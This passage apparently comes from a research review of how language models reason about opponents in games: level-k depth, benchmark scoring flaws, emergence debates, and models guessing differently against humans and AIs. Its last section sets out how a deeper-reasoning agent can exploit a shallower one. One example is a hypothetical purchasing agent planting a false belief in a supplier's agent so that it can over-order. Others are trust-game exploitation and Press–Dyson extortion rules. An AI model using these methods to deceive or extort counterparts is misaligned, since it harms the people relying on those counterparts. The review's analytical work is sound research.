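The past moves contained deliberate noise, so an opponent usually made the best response for its level but sometimes made a slightly less profitable move. The scoring, however, counted a reply as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent who never deviates. The effect of this mismatch can be calculated from the published sampling rule. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-4 opponent makes its level-4 move about 94 percent of the time, so the noise is harmless. In the auction, this opponent bids 4 about 63 percent of the time and mostly 5 or 6 otherwise. The correct reply of 5 earns 4.0 on average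 against it, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9. In the demand game, the opponent demands 16 less than half the time and often asks for less. The correct demand of 15 earns 5.6 on average, while a demand of 12 earns 8.9.

A model that replied well to the history it saw would therefore be scored as one level off in the auction and several levels off in the demand game. The actual errors fit this pattern. If we accept answers within one level of the target, accuracy rises to between 77.5 and 89.5 percent in the auction but reaches at most 6 percent in the demand game. The scoring has a similar problem at the deepest level of the modified 11–20 game, where models named 70 instead of the "correct" 50 in 64 of 80 trials, although their written reasoning had almost always identified the opponent. By the same calculation, 70 was the better choice because it guaranteed 70 points, while 50 earned about 68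 on average. So these low scores are weak evidence that the models can't infer an opponent's depth.

Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether a model's written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. They call this explicit mentalising. Across all levels of noise, every model was more accurate in trials with explicit mentalising than in trials without it: 40 percent against 19 for Sonnet, 30 against 12 for Qwen, 21 against 10 for DeepSeek and 21 against 16 for Gemma.

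The conclusion that explicit mentalising substantially improves performance rests only on a correlation. A model may mentalise explicitly more often in games where the right answer is easier to find. The models that mentalised most also did not do best overall. Sonnet mentalised in 6 percent of trials and DeepSeek in 66 percent, yet Sonnet was slightly more accurate on average.

### Has the model seen the game before?

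A model can also choose the right action because the answer was in its training data. The prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game appear in many textbooks and papers, usually with their solutions.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on randomly generated payoff tables with no names or story. The games were zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), and the model had to give equilibrium strategies for both players. It solved familiar named games perfectly, but it solved only 34 percent of random games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even though a game counted as solved if any of four attempts came close to equilibrium.

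Even if random games are harder than textbook ones, that can't explain the whole drop. The model solved 34 percent of the two-action games, while a player who always picks the action with the best worst case would have solved 72 percent. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success on those games to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples led it to match templates instead of calculating.

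Training helped a lot. After practice on random games with two or three actions, the same model solved 61 percent of five-action games. The researchers also hid three-action games inside 12 × 12 tables by adding options that no sensible player would choose. The trained model solved 95 percent of these, but only 1 percent of ordinary 12 × 12 games. It had apparently learned to discard inferior options, which is part of strategic reasoning. However, the results come mostly from one small model, and finding an equilibrium doesn't require modeling a particular opponent.

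In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4), DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large on altered versions of familiar games. When they kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but took the names of the actions from the stag hunt, the stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became more erratic.

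Models had more trouble when the payoffs changed. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. The equilibrium is then to play scissors 60 percent of the time and the other two moves 20 percent each. Stronger models adapted better, but many models still played each move about a third of the time. Against an exactly even split, an opponent who always plays paper would win an average of two thirds of a point per round.

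The labels on actions can also affect a model's choices with little effect on its estimate of the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues relabelled and reordered the two actions in their games. The models' estimates hardly changed, whether the researchers read them from the activations or asked the models to state them. But the models' choices were biased towards the action labelled A, even when it came second. Stating the estimate in the prompt removed much of this bias.

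One remedy is to keep producing new games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates them automatically, partly because models may soon reach the top score on the standard ones. But random games have the older problem that different depths of reasoning may lead to the same action. Ring 11–20 is useful because it is new and lets researchers tell those depths apart by the action chosen.

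### Estimating depth from many choices

Players make mistakes, and the same player may reason at different depths on different occasions. Many researchers therefore estimate a player's depth of reasoning by fitting a statistical model to a long series of choices instead of inferring it from a single action.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, recorded the choices of six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in fifteen small games of 30 rounds each. They then estimated in two ways which mixture of levels from 0 to 3 best accounted for the choices. In the level-k version, each level responds to the one directly below, while in the Poisson cognitive hierarchy version, each level responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

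The average levels were between about 0.4 and 1.2. Showing a model the record of earlier rounds raised its level in every case, to 1.5 for Llama in the level-k version. Letting it discuss the game with an adviser, another model of the same type, lowered the level for five of the six models. GPT-4o's level fell from 1.1 to 0.6. These estimates therefore depend on the setting as well as the model.

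Liu and colleagues stopped at level 3 because deeper levels hardly improved the fit, but the models may still have reasoned more deeply. In a game with two actions, at most two levels above level 0 can differ in what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the fifteen games, all levels above 0 choose the same action. The extra levels would therefore have predicted the same actions as the shallower ones, however deeply the models were reasoning. Liu and colleagues also support their method by noting that a model's play changed little from one opponent to another, but a player that adjusts its depth to suit its opponent would fail that check.

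Quantal response equilibrium measures how closely a player's choices follow the payoffs, instead of assigning the player a level. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), and each player's expected payoffs allow for the other player's mistakes. At λ = 0, play is random. When λ is large, the player almost always takes the best action. If two actions have expected payoffs of 3 and 2, a player with λ = 1 picks the better one 73 percent of the time, and a player with λ = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. Unlike a simple level-k model, this method includes the plausible assumption that people make large mistakes less often than small ones. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of it to 22 language models.

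The fitted λ depends on the units of the payoffs and on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, which makes it a poor measure of rationality. If we count the payoffs in cents instead of dollars, they become a hundred times larger and the fitted λ becomes a hundred times smaller, although the player has done nothing differently.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their own earlier results and found further problems. In their bluffing game, each player has a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high, which the opponent may challenge. Seven language models bluffed at rates ranging from 11 to 73 percent. A language model's usual bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model the researchers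 tried, so the extra theory about payoffs and opponents had added nothing to the predictions.

Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to between 65 and 67 percent, but left Claude Haiku's near 59 percent. The first release had reported the reverse because of an error in the analysis. Its limit on answer length had also made some models return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves, so some of the "strategic behaviour" in that release came from the software rather than a language model.

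### Adjusting depth to the opponent

Because the best depth is one step beyond the opponent's, a good test should vary the opponent's depth. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, did this with rock-paper-scissors, replacing the usual names with the letters J, Q and Z. A single move reveals little about a player's depth, because if a level-0 player chooses rock, level 1 chooses paper, level 2 chooses scissors and level 3 chooses rock again. The researchers therefore ran 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2.

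GPT-5 earned more than human players against all three programs, and its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated. The human players' scores fell slightly, and those of an older DeepSeek chat model fell steeply. The researchers fitted a statistical model that tracks a player's apparent beliefs about its opponent's depth of reasoning. It placed GPT-5 one level above the opponent in all three cases. The human players showed this pattern clearly only against the level-0 program.

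The comparison with people was not quite fair, because the human players had three seconds per move and faced all three programs in turn, while each copy of GPT-5 faced one program in a fresh game. The analysis of beliefs also left out almost half the rounds, because the fitted model found no dominant belief in them. But GPT-5's rising scores don't depend on that analysis, and they are good evidence that it could work out from a level-2 opponent's moves how to beat it, without being told its level.

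Sohail and colleagues also found that asking a model to predict its opponent's move can change how deeply it appears to reason. In their second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Playing the employee, GPT-4.1 shirked about 95 percent of the time. When the prompt first asked it to predict the employer's move, its play became much more varied and best fitted a second-order model, in which players consider how their own choices affect the opponent's expectations. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted to the same pattern and earned more, but its predictions were worse than chance, so a high fitted depth doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the opponent.

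### Humans, other AIs and copies

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested how deeply eight models can reason about an opponent and how deeply they actually do. They used the guessing game, the original 11–20 game and a new six-action game with no story behind it. Most of the models could find the best response to an opponent whose reasoning level was stated, even when this took a fairly long chain of reasoning. In the guessing game they sometimes made arithmetic errors, which a calculator would fix.

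When the prompt no longer stated the opponent's level, six of the eight models usually stopped at level 3 or 4 in the guessing game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning wrote out steps past the number it finally chose in 37 percent of its runs, and o3 did so in 21 percent. Nagel's results showed that stopping early makes sense against human opponents.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then told the models who they were playing. The table shows the level that each model's guesses most often matched. An ∞ means the model guessed 0.

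| Model | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| o3-mini | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 2 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | ∞ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | ∞ | 5 | ∞ |

All eight models reasoned fewer levels deep against people than against language models, and all chose 0 against themselves. Some wrote that a language model learns from human data and would probably reason one level deeper than a human, so they should go deeper still.

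Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, found much the same in a larger test of 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played the guessing game 50 times against each of three types of opponent: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. The typical guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI, and twelve of these models dropped directly from around 20 to 0. The other seven models, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or behaved oddly. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against everyone, and GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0.

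Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness and says that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank other AIs above humans is strong, at least as a description of how they play. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. Only 8 of the 21 models had a lower median guess for "AI models like you" than for other AIs, although the average guess was lower in 20. The phrase "like you" may simply indicate that the opponents will all reason in the same way, which is useful information whether or not the model has any view of itself.

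If every player is an exact copy and names the same number, they all tie whatever the number is, so they do no better by all naming 0 than by all naming 50. The models seem to have applied the standard equilibrium argument for highly rational players without using the fact that their opponents would do exactly as they did.

The models in both studies changed their play because of how the opponent was labelled, before the opponent had done anything. This could affect cooperation. In the small traveller's dilemma, a model that expects a person to stop at level 1 should name $3. A model that expects another AI to reason without limit should name $2, so two such models would get $2 each.

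## Does strategic modelling appear at a threshold or by degrees?

In Kim's guessing game, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically named 50 whoever it was playing, while most newer models named lower numbers against AIs than against people. Two hypotheses could explain a difference like this. On the threshold hypothesis, models below a certain size, or without a certain kind of training, can't model a counterpart at all, and models just past that point do it well. On the gradual hypothesis, models improve a little at a time, and their behaviour only seems to change suddenly.

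If there is a real threshold, scores should jump even on tests that give partial credit, and even between models that differ only slightly. Scores on easy and hard tests of the same ability should jump at about the same point. If progress is gradual, partial-credit scores should improve well before models start to pass, and the apparent jump should come later on harder tests. Lake could see a gradual change coming by testing each new version of Hill's agent, but it would have little warning of a true threshold.

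### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose Hill's agent can take advantage of Lake's only by getting four things right: what Lake's agent believes about the next delivery, what it most wants to avoid, how much it will order, and the best reply to that order. If Hill's agent gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability p⁴. With k things to get right, the probability is p^k.

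| Accuracy on each step | One step | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

An agent whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent goes from nearly always failing a four-step task to usually succeeding. The longer the task, the higher the accuracy at which success seems to jump. The success rate passes 50 percent when accuracy on each step reaches 84 percent for a four-step task and 93 percent for a ten-step task.

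The formula is a rough guide, since steps in real reasoning are rarely independent. It also assumes that all errors occur within individual steps, whereas Zhang and Sarkar found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the wrong number of steps.

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many reported sudden gains came from the choice of score, though it did not claim that sudden gains never happen. On arithmetic problems, the usual score counted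 an answer as right only if every digit was right. When the paper counted wrong characters instead, the same models improved smoothly with size.

The smoother score is better for predicting how future models will perform, but a counterpart's losses may follow the all-or-nothing score. In Zhang and Sarkar's ring game, for example, a player earns the bonus only for naming exactly the right number, so the payoff is all-or-nothing too.

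### Belief tracking across sizes and during training

The longest series of comparable models was tested on false-belief stories. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 short passages to 41 open models from five families. The passages resembled the Sally story, except that in half of them the first character watches the move. The model had to complete the last sentence. The models averaged 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Scores rose with size, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.5 percent, and beat a version more than twice as large. People scored 83 percent.

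This looks like a gradual change, though the researchers fitted a straight line, which can't reveal a sudden jump. They also report that 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that the models' answers shifted enough to pass a statistical test. A model just short of the cut-off may differ very little from one just past it, so this count doesn't show that some models have the ability and others lack it.

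Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found what they describe as a sharp change between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters paint the same object different colours, and a third sees only one of them do it. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed to answer reliably, while three with 7 billion succeeded. However, they show the change within a single model family only for Qwen2.5, and they tested no sizes in between, so a steep but gradual improvement would look the same as a sudden one.

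The smaller Qwen model also performed well above chance, answering 87 percent of the questions correctly. Steele and colleagues count this as a failure because the model scored 28 points higher when the painter the character had seen came last, which suggests that it partly relied on repeating the last colour mentioned. But those figures imply that it scored nearly 100 percent in that order and about 73 percent in the other, while picking one of the two colours at random would give 50 percent.

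Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved at different points in training. Pythia is an older family trained on roughly a tenth as much text, and its models stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, despite its much longer training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training. So if there is a threshold here, size alone doesn't determine it.

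The 13-billion-parameter model improved suddenly on some false-belief passages, but at the same time it got suddenly worse on passages where the character had watched the object being moved and knew where it was. The losses came in passages ending with a phrase like "David thinks the wine is in the", as if the model had started to treat "thinks" as a sign that David was wrong. That doesn't look like a new ability, since getting better at tracking David's beliefs would have helped with both kinds of passage. The scoring probably also made the changes look more abrupt than they were. An answer counted as right if the model gave the correct location a higher probability than the other one, so a small shift in probability could flip many answers at once.

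Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off across finished models, with larger ones doing better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief stories. A study that used only false-belief stories would have missed this decline.

### Reasoning models and depth

The boldest claim of a threshold concerns depth of reasoning. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) says that strategic reasoning is virtually absent from standard language models and arrived with reasoning models, in the sharpest transition so far. Kader and Lee collected 100 answers per game from three models of each kind and estimated the average number of reasoning steps behind the answers. The first three columns of the table are versions of the guessing game, and the first three models are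 the standard ones.

| Model | ⅔ of average, 11 players | ⅔ of average, 2 players | 4/3 of average, 11 players | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.00 |

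The two kinds of model differ clearly only in the two-player game, which is a poor test of strategic modelling because the lower number always wins. A player who notices this can name 0 without thinking about the opponent, so o1-preview's seven steps may reflect only this one observation about the rules.

When the target is four thirds of the average, guesses should climb towards 100 instead of falling towards 0. All six models answered questions about the rules and the best reply correctly, but five of them showed no steps of reasoning in their play. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training data mostly covered the downward version. A general improvement in modelling other players should have carried over to the upward version.

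In the 11–20 game, each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 20 if the number is one less than the opponent's. People averaged about three steps of reasoning, well above every model, although a second way of fitting the data put Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at roughly the human level.

A less familiar guessing game provides better evidence for a threshold. Each of two players has their own range of numbers and their own multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to the other player's guess times that multiplier. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly every question about best replies wrong, so Kader and Lee left them out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.7 steps of reasoning, the three reasoning models averaged 1.5, 1.9 and 2.8, and people averaged 1.8.

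Even here, the reasoning models were newer than the standard models from the same makers and differed from them in more than reasoning training. Kader and Lee expect later standard models to pick up some of the skill, for example by learning from the output of reasoning models. And comparing two groups can't show what happens when a model has had only a little reasoning training.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* compares Llama 3.1 8B with a Llama of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The R1-trained model's estimated depth was higher in four games and lower in seven. Size didn't reliably help either. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher estimate than Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifty times larger, in eight of thirteen games. Jia and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine the quality of reasoning.

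That may be true, but these estimates support it only weakly. The statistical model has a second parameter, γ, which works much like λ in quantal response equilibrium. If γ is zero, choices are random at every level, so they contain no information about depth. The published γ is zero for at least one of the two standard Llama models in ten of the thirteen games. In the other three, the small model has the higher estimated depth twice and the large one once.

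A high estimate can also come from reasoning that doesn't involve predicting anyone. In the basic competitive game, o1 had the highest estimated depth, at 4.7 steps. But in its written reasoning it nearly always looked for the option with the best worst case, which a player can find without predicting what the opponent will do.

### Six sizes of one model

Comparing models from one family avoids some of these problems. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether depth rises with size, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

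In the two-thirds guessing game, guesses fell with each increase in model size at three of the five temperature settings, but only after Teo excluded the 3-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, which broke the pattern. Four sizes remained, and the probability that four numbers fall into a given order by chance is 1 in 24. This matches the published p-value of 0.042, which is not adjusted for the exclusions.

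The first exception, the 3-billion model, guessed about 0.9 when Teo ran it heavily compressed, 44.5 with milder compression and 39.2 with the least. A guess of 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps of reasoning and the other two to less than one, so changing the compression produced a larger jump than any difference in size. The second, the 32-billion model, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is shallower than level 1 if the count starts from 50, but it is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the largest model may have taken two steps from a different starting point.

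Teo's other test was a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and each token a player puts into a shared pot pays every player 0.4 tokens. Teo told the models what the others contributed on average and measured how the models' own contributions changed. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34 and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70, depending on temperature. Humans usually add 0.5 to 0.7.

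This is a fairly clear slope for three sizes. Teo treats it as a counterpart to depth, but it seems closer to a measure of reciprocity, because a contributed token returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, and the best response is therefore to contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

Teo also predicted that models would not adjust their level during a repeated game. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs about the other players. But each model played with copies of itself. Human contributions fall partly because cooperative players react to free-riders, and a model has little to react to when its copies all keep contributing. In Kader and Lee's guessing game, where each round's result gave players a reason to go lower, all six models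 lowered their guesses over ten rounds, and all but Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to 0.

The last round is a better test of whether models work out what to do from the situation. Nobody can retaliate after it, but the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, even when the prompt identified the round as the last. But it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in games of uncertain length than in games of known length. Teo suggests that the model recalls a response associated with a type of game instead of calculating one. Larger models in another benchmark that Teo cites do defect in the last round, so this calculation may appear somewhere above 32 billion parameters.

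### Having an ability and using it

So far, the evidence mostly shows what models did, and a model may be able to reason about a counterpart but not do it. Wagner and colleagues distinguish deciding to model another mind from modelling it correctly. They argue that existing benchmarks don't test the decision, because the question already indicates that the model should consider another mind.

To check this, they took 100 questions from each of two benchmarks and asked three OpenAI models only how many layers of belief each question involved. GPT-4o was right 86 to 100 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 81 to 84 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 43 to 53 percent. The scores were identical whether or not the models had seen the story, so they needed only the wording of the question. By contrast, Hill's purchasing agent is instructed to order gloves, and nothing in its instructions indicates that Lake's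 agent has beliefs worth thinking about.

Kader and Lee's standard models also did less than they were capable of. In the basic guessing game, they could give the best reply when told what the others had chosen. Without that information, they reasoned less deeply than o1-preview, but they reasoned more deeply when given feedback.

Sometimes changing the procedure is enough to close the gap. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) describes a method in which a language model predicts the opponent's move in a separate session and then responds to that prediction. The process can be repeated for further levels. The paper reports that this method produced deeper strategic thinking but used more computation. Similarly, GPT-4.1 played differently in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game when it was asked to predict the employer's move.

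General instructions to reason step by step are less dependable. Jia and colleagues highlight the basic competitive game, where such a prompt raised Claude 3 Opus's estimated depth from 1.1 to 4.3 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5. But across all the games with usable estimates, the prompt lowered Claude's depth in nine of twelve and raised GPT-4o's in nine of thirteen.

Information about the partner can also affect a model's behaviour. Za, Panos and Čuhel studied over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. Their cooperation apparently depended on the correlation, which a user can mention or leave out of a prompt.

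An agent can therefore cross a behavioural threshold without becoming more capable. Suppose Hill's agent is right 99 percent of the time on each of the four steps, but considers Lake's agent in only one week out of twenty. It completes the chain in about 5 percent of weeks. If Hill adds a line telling it to predict Lake's order first, and the agent follows that instruction in nineteen weeks out of twenty, the figure rises to 91 percent. Training that rewards the agent for saving money could have the same effect, by making it consider Lake's agent more often. If the agent were asked directly about Lake's beliefs, it would score the same before and after either change.

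### Where there is a step and where there is a slope

Belief tracking seems to improve gradually, at least in open models, and it depends on training data as well as model size. There is a stronger case for a sudden jump in depth of reasoning between standard and reasoning models, but its size varies so much from game to game that a single threshold for strategic modelling seems unlikely. The clearest sudden changes are in whether a model uses an ability it already has.

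None of these studies compares models from one family, across sizes or stages of training, on inferring a counterpart's incentives or trying to change the counterpart's beliefs. Ackerman's teammate game tests 28 models on acting on beliefs, but they differ in maker, age and training. The comparisons of size and training also rely on models from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and Sarkar tested newer models in August 2026, but only one from each of four makers.

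A better experiment would save copies of one model throughout its reasoning training and have each copy play against opponents with several known depths of strategic reasoning. Researchers could score every reasoning step as well as the final choice, and run each game with and without an instruction to predict the opponent. If the final choices improved suddenly while the separate steps improved smoothly, the likely explanation would be that a correct choice depends on many correct steps, so small improvements in each step compound. If the jump disappeared once every copy had the instruction, training would mainly have changed how often the model used an ability it already had.

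## How can a player who reasons more deeply exploit one who reasons less?

Predicting an opponent by reasoning one step further is an advantage, as GPT-5's scores in rock-paper-scissors showed. In a longer relationship, the deeper player can also mislead its partner about what kind of player it is, or follow a rule under which the partner does best by accepting an unfair share. Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from mathematics and small simulated players, not from language models.

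### Beliefs nested inside beliefs

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates deception with a standard model, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP). An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters, such as whether a shipment of gloves has reached the wholesaler. In the interactive version, the other agent's type is also hidden. The type includes that agent's preferences and beliefs, including any beliefs about the first agent.

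The levels here are numbered from 0, as in the guessing game, although the paper starts at −1. A level-0 player reacts to events without modelling anyone. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and tries to find out which type of level-0 player it faces. A level-2 player assumes that its opponent is at level 1, so it tracks what the opponent believes as well as what the opponent wants.

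Players learn by Bayes' rule. After each move, a level-1 player updates its belief in every type on its list:

new belief in a type ∝ P(move | type, history) × old belief in that type

The symbol ∝ means that the player then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A level-2 player does the same for every combination of a type and a belief:

new belief in (type, belief) ∝ P(move | type, earlier belief) × P(belief | earlier belief, own last move) × old belief in (type, earlier belief)

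The middle term makes deception possible. It describes how the opponent's belief changes in response to the level-2 player's own move. The level-2 player can therefore simulate different moves and pick the one that leads the opponent to the most profitable belief.

A level-1 player has no matching defence, because its list of possible opponents contains only level-0 players. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability within that list, so the probability of a level-2 opponent stays at zero whatever the player observes. It also cannot simply add level-2 players to the list. A level-2 player has a model of level-1 players, so to represent one, a level-1 player would need a model containing a model of itself, including the list it was trying to extend. The same problem arises at every level, so a player at level k cannot represent one at level k + 1.

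This limit applies to players built this way. A person who realises they have been fooled can start to think one level deeper, but they will then have the same blind spot one level up.

### Planting a false belief

The simulated players play a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

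A level-0 sender is either random or self-interested. The random sender picks every offer at random and ignores rejections. The self-interested sender starts with an offer near zero, then offers more after a rejection and less after an acceptance, up to a fixed limit that leaves it at least a tenth of the money in some games and at least half in others.

A level-1 receiver copes well with both self-interested and random senders. It rejects offers from a sender it believes is self-interested until they stop improving. If it believes the sender is random, it accepts any offer, because rejecting one doesn't affect the next.

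The level-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a self-interested sender would rarely make. Suppose a random sender opens by offering half the money one time in 11, while each type of self-interested sender does so one time in 200. If the receiver initially thinks the three types are equally likely, this offer raises its belief that the sender is random from 33 to 90 percent.

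The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a long run of low offers as any other particular sequence, so the receiver keeps believing that the sender is random and keeps accepting. A person would probably find such a run suspicious. In simulations by Alon and colleagues, the sender kept between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum. The receiver applied Bayes' rule correctly but lost money because the true explanation was not among the hypotheses it considered.

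A level-3 receiver does consider that explanation. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a related paper by several of the same researchers, adds such a receiver. It recognises the generous opening as a likely trick and tries to deceive the sender in return. It would gain from any offer above zero, but it rejects low ones to pass for a receiver with a higher minimum. A sender that insists on keeping half then raises its offers. The sender's role still has the advantage in this game, but the level-3 receiver narrows the gap.

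Hill's purchasing agent could use the same trick on Lake's. Suppose Lake's agent believes that Hill's orders depend only on how many patients Hill admits. It then has no reason to retaliate when Hill orders too much, since retaliation wouldn't change the number of patients. Hill's agent could encourage this belief by varying its orders for no obvious reason for a few weeks, and could then over-order at any time.

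### Partners who lose patience

*A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017) applies nested beliefs to a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends a units and the trustee returns b, the investor ends the round with 20 − a + b and the trustee with 3a − b.

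When the investor sends all 20 units and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each has 30. The trustee could keep all 60, but would probably receive little in later rounds. A trustee who understands that the investor is learning about them therefore has a selfish reason to be generous early on. If the investor always sends everything, and the trustee returns half for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, the trustee finishes with 330 units and the investor with 270. Alon and colleagues count this model among the earlier demonstrations that deeper players can take advantage of shallower ones. Reasoning more deeply seems to stop helping at some point, though, as Hula and colleagues saw no new patterns of play above the level they number 4.

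They also compared the model with the choices of 93 pairs of people. In 55 of the pairs, the trustee had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, which often involves sudden breakdowns of trust. An earlier version of the model overestimated investment in these pairs by about 40 percent because it assumed that people stay in the same frame of mind throughout. In one exchange, a poor return in round 3 led the investor to send nothing in round 4, and a poor return in round 6 had the same effect in round 7. After a generous return in round 8, the investor began sending money again, but never much.

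Hula and colleagues therefore let players become irritated. An irritated player may refuse to cooperate at all and may reason less deeply. A partner who doesn't foresee this can destroy a profitable relationship by taking slightly too much. So a would-be exploiter has to predict both how its partner plays now and how that might change.

### Extortion without deception

The methods so far give the partner a false belief, but Press and Dyson's *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) describes a way to exploit a partner without hiding anything. In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortion strategy guarantees that the player's surplus is a fixed multiple of the partner's. The surplus is a player's average score minus the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 point in the hospitals' game.

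Suppose Hill's agent aims for three times Lake's surplus. It needs only four numbers: its probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, CD means that Hill cooperated and Lake defected.

| Last round | Hill's surplus | Lake's surplus | Hill's − 3 × Lake's | Hill's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
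| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is the last move by Hill's agent (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) plus 1/26 of the number in the column before it. Any positive fraction up to 1/13 would keep all four results between 0 and 1, and Press and Dyson chose the middle of that range.

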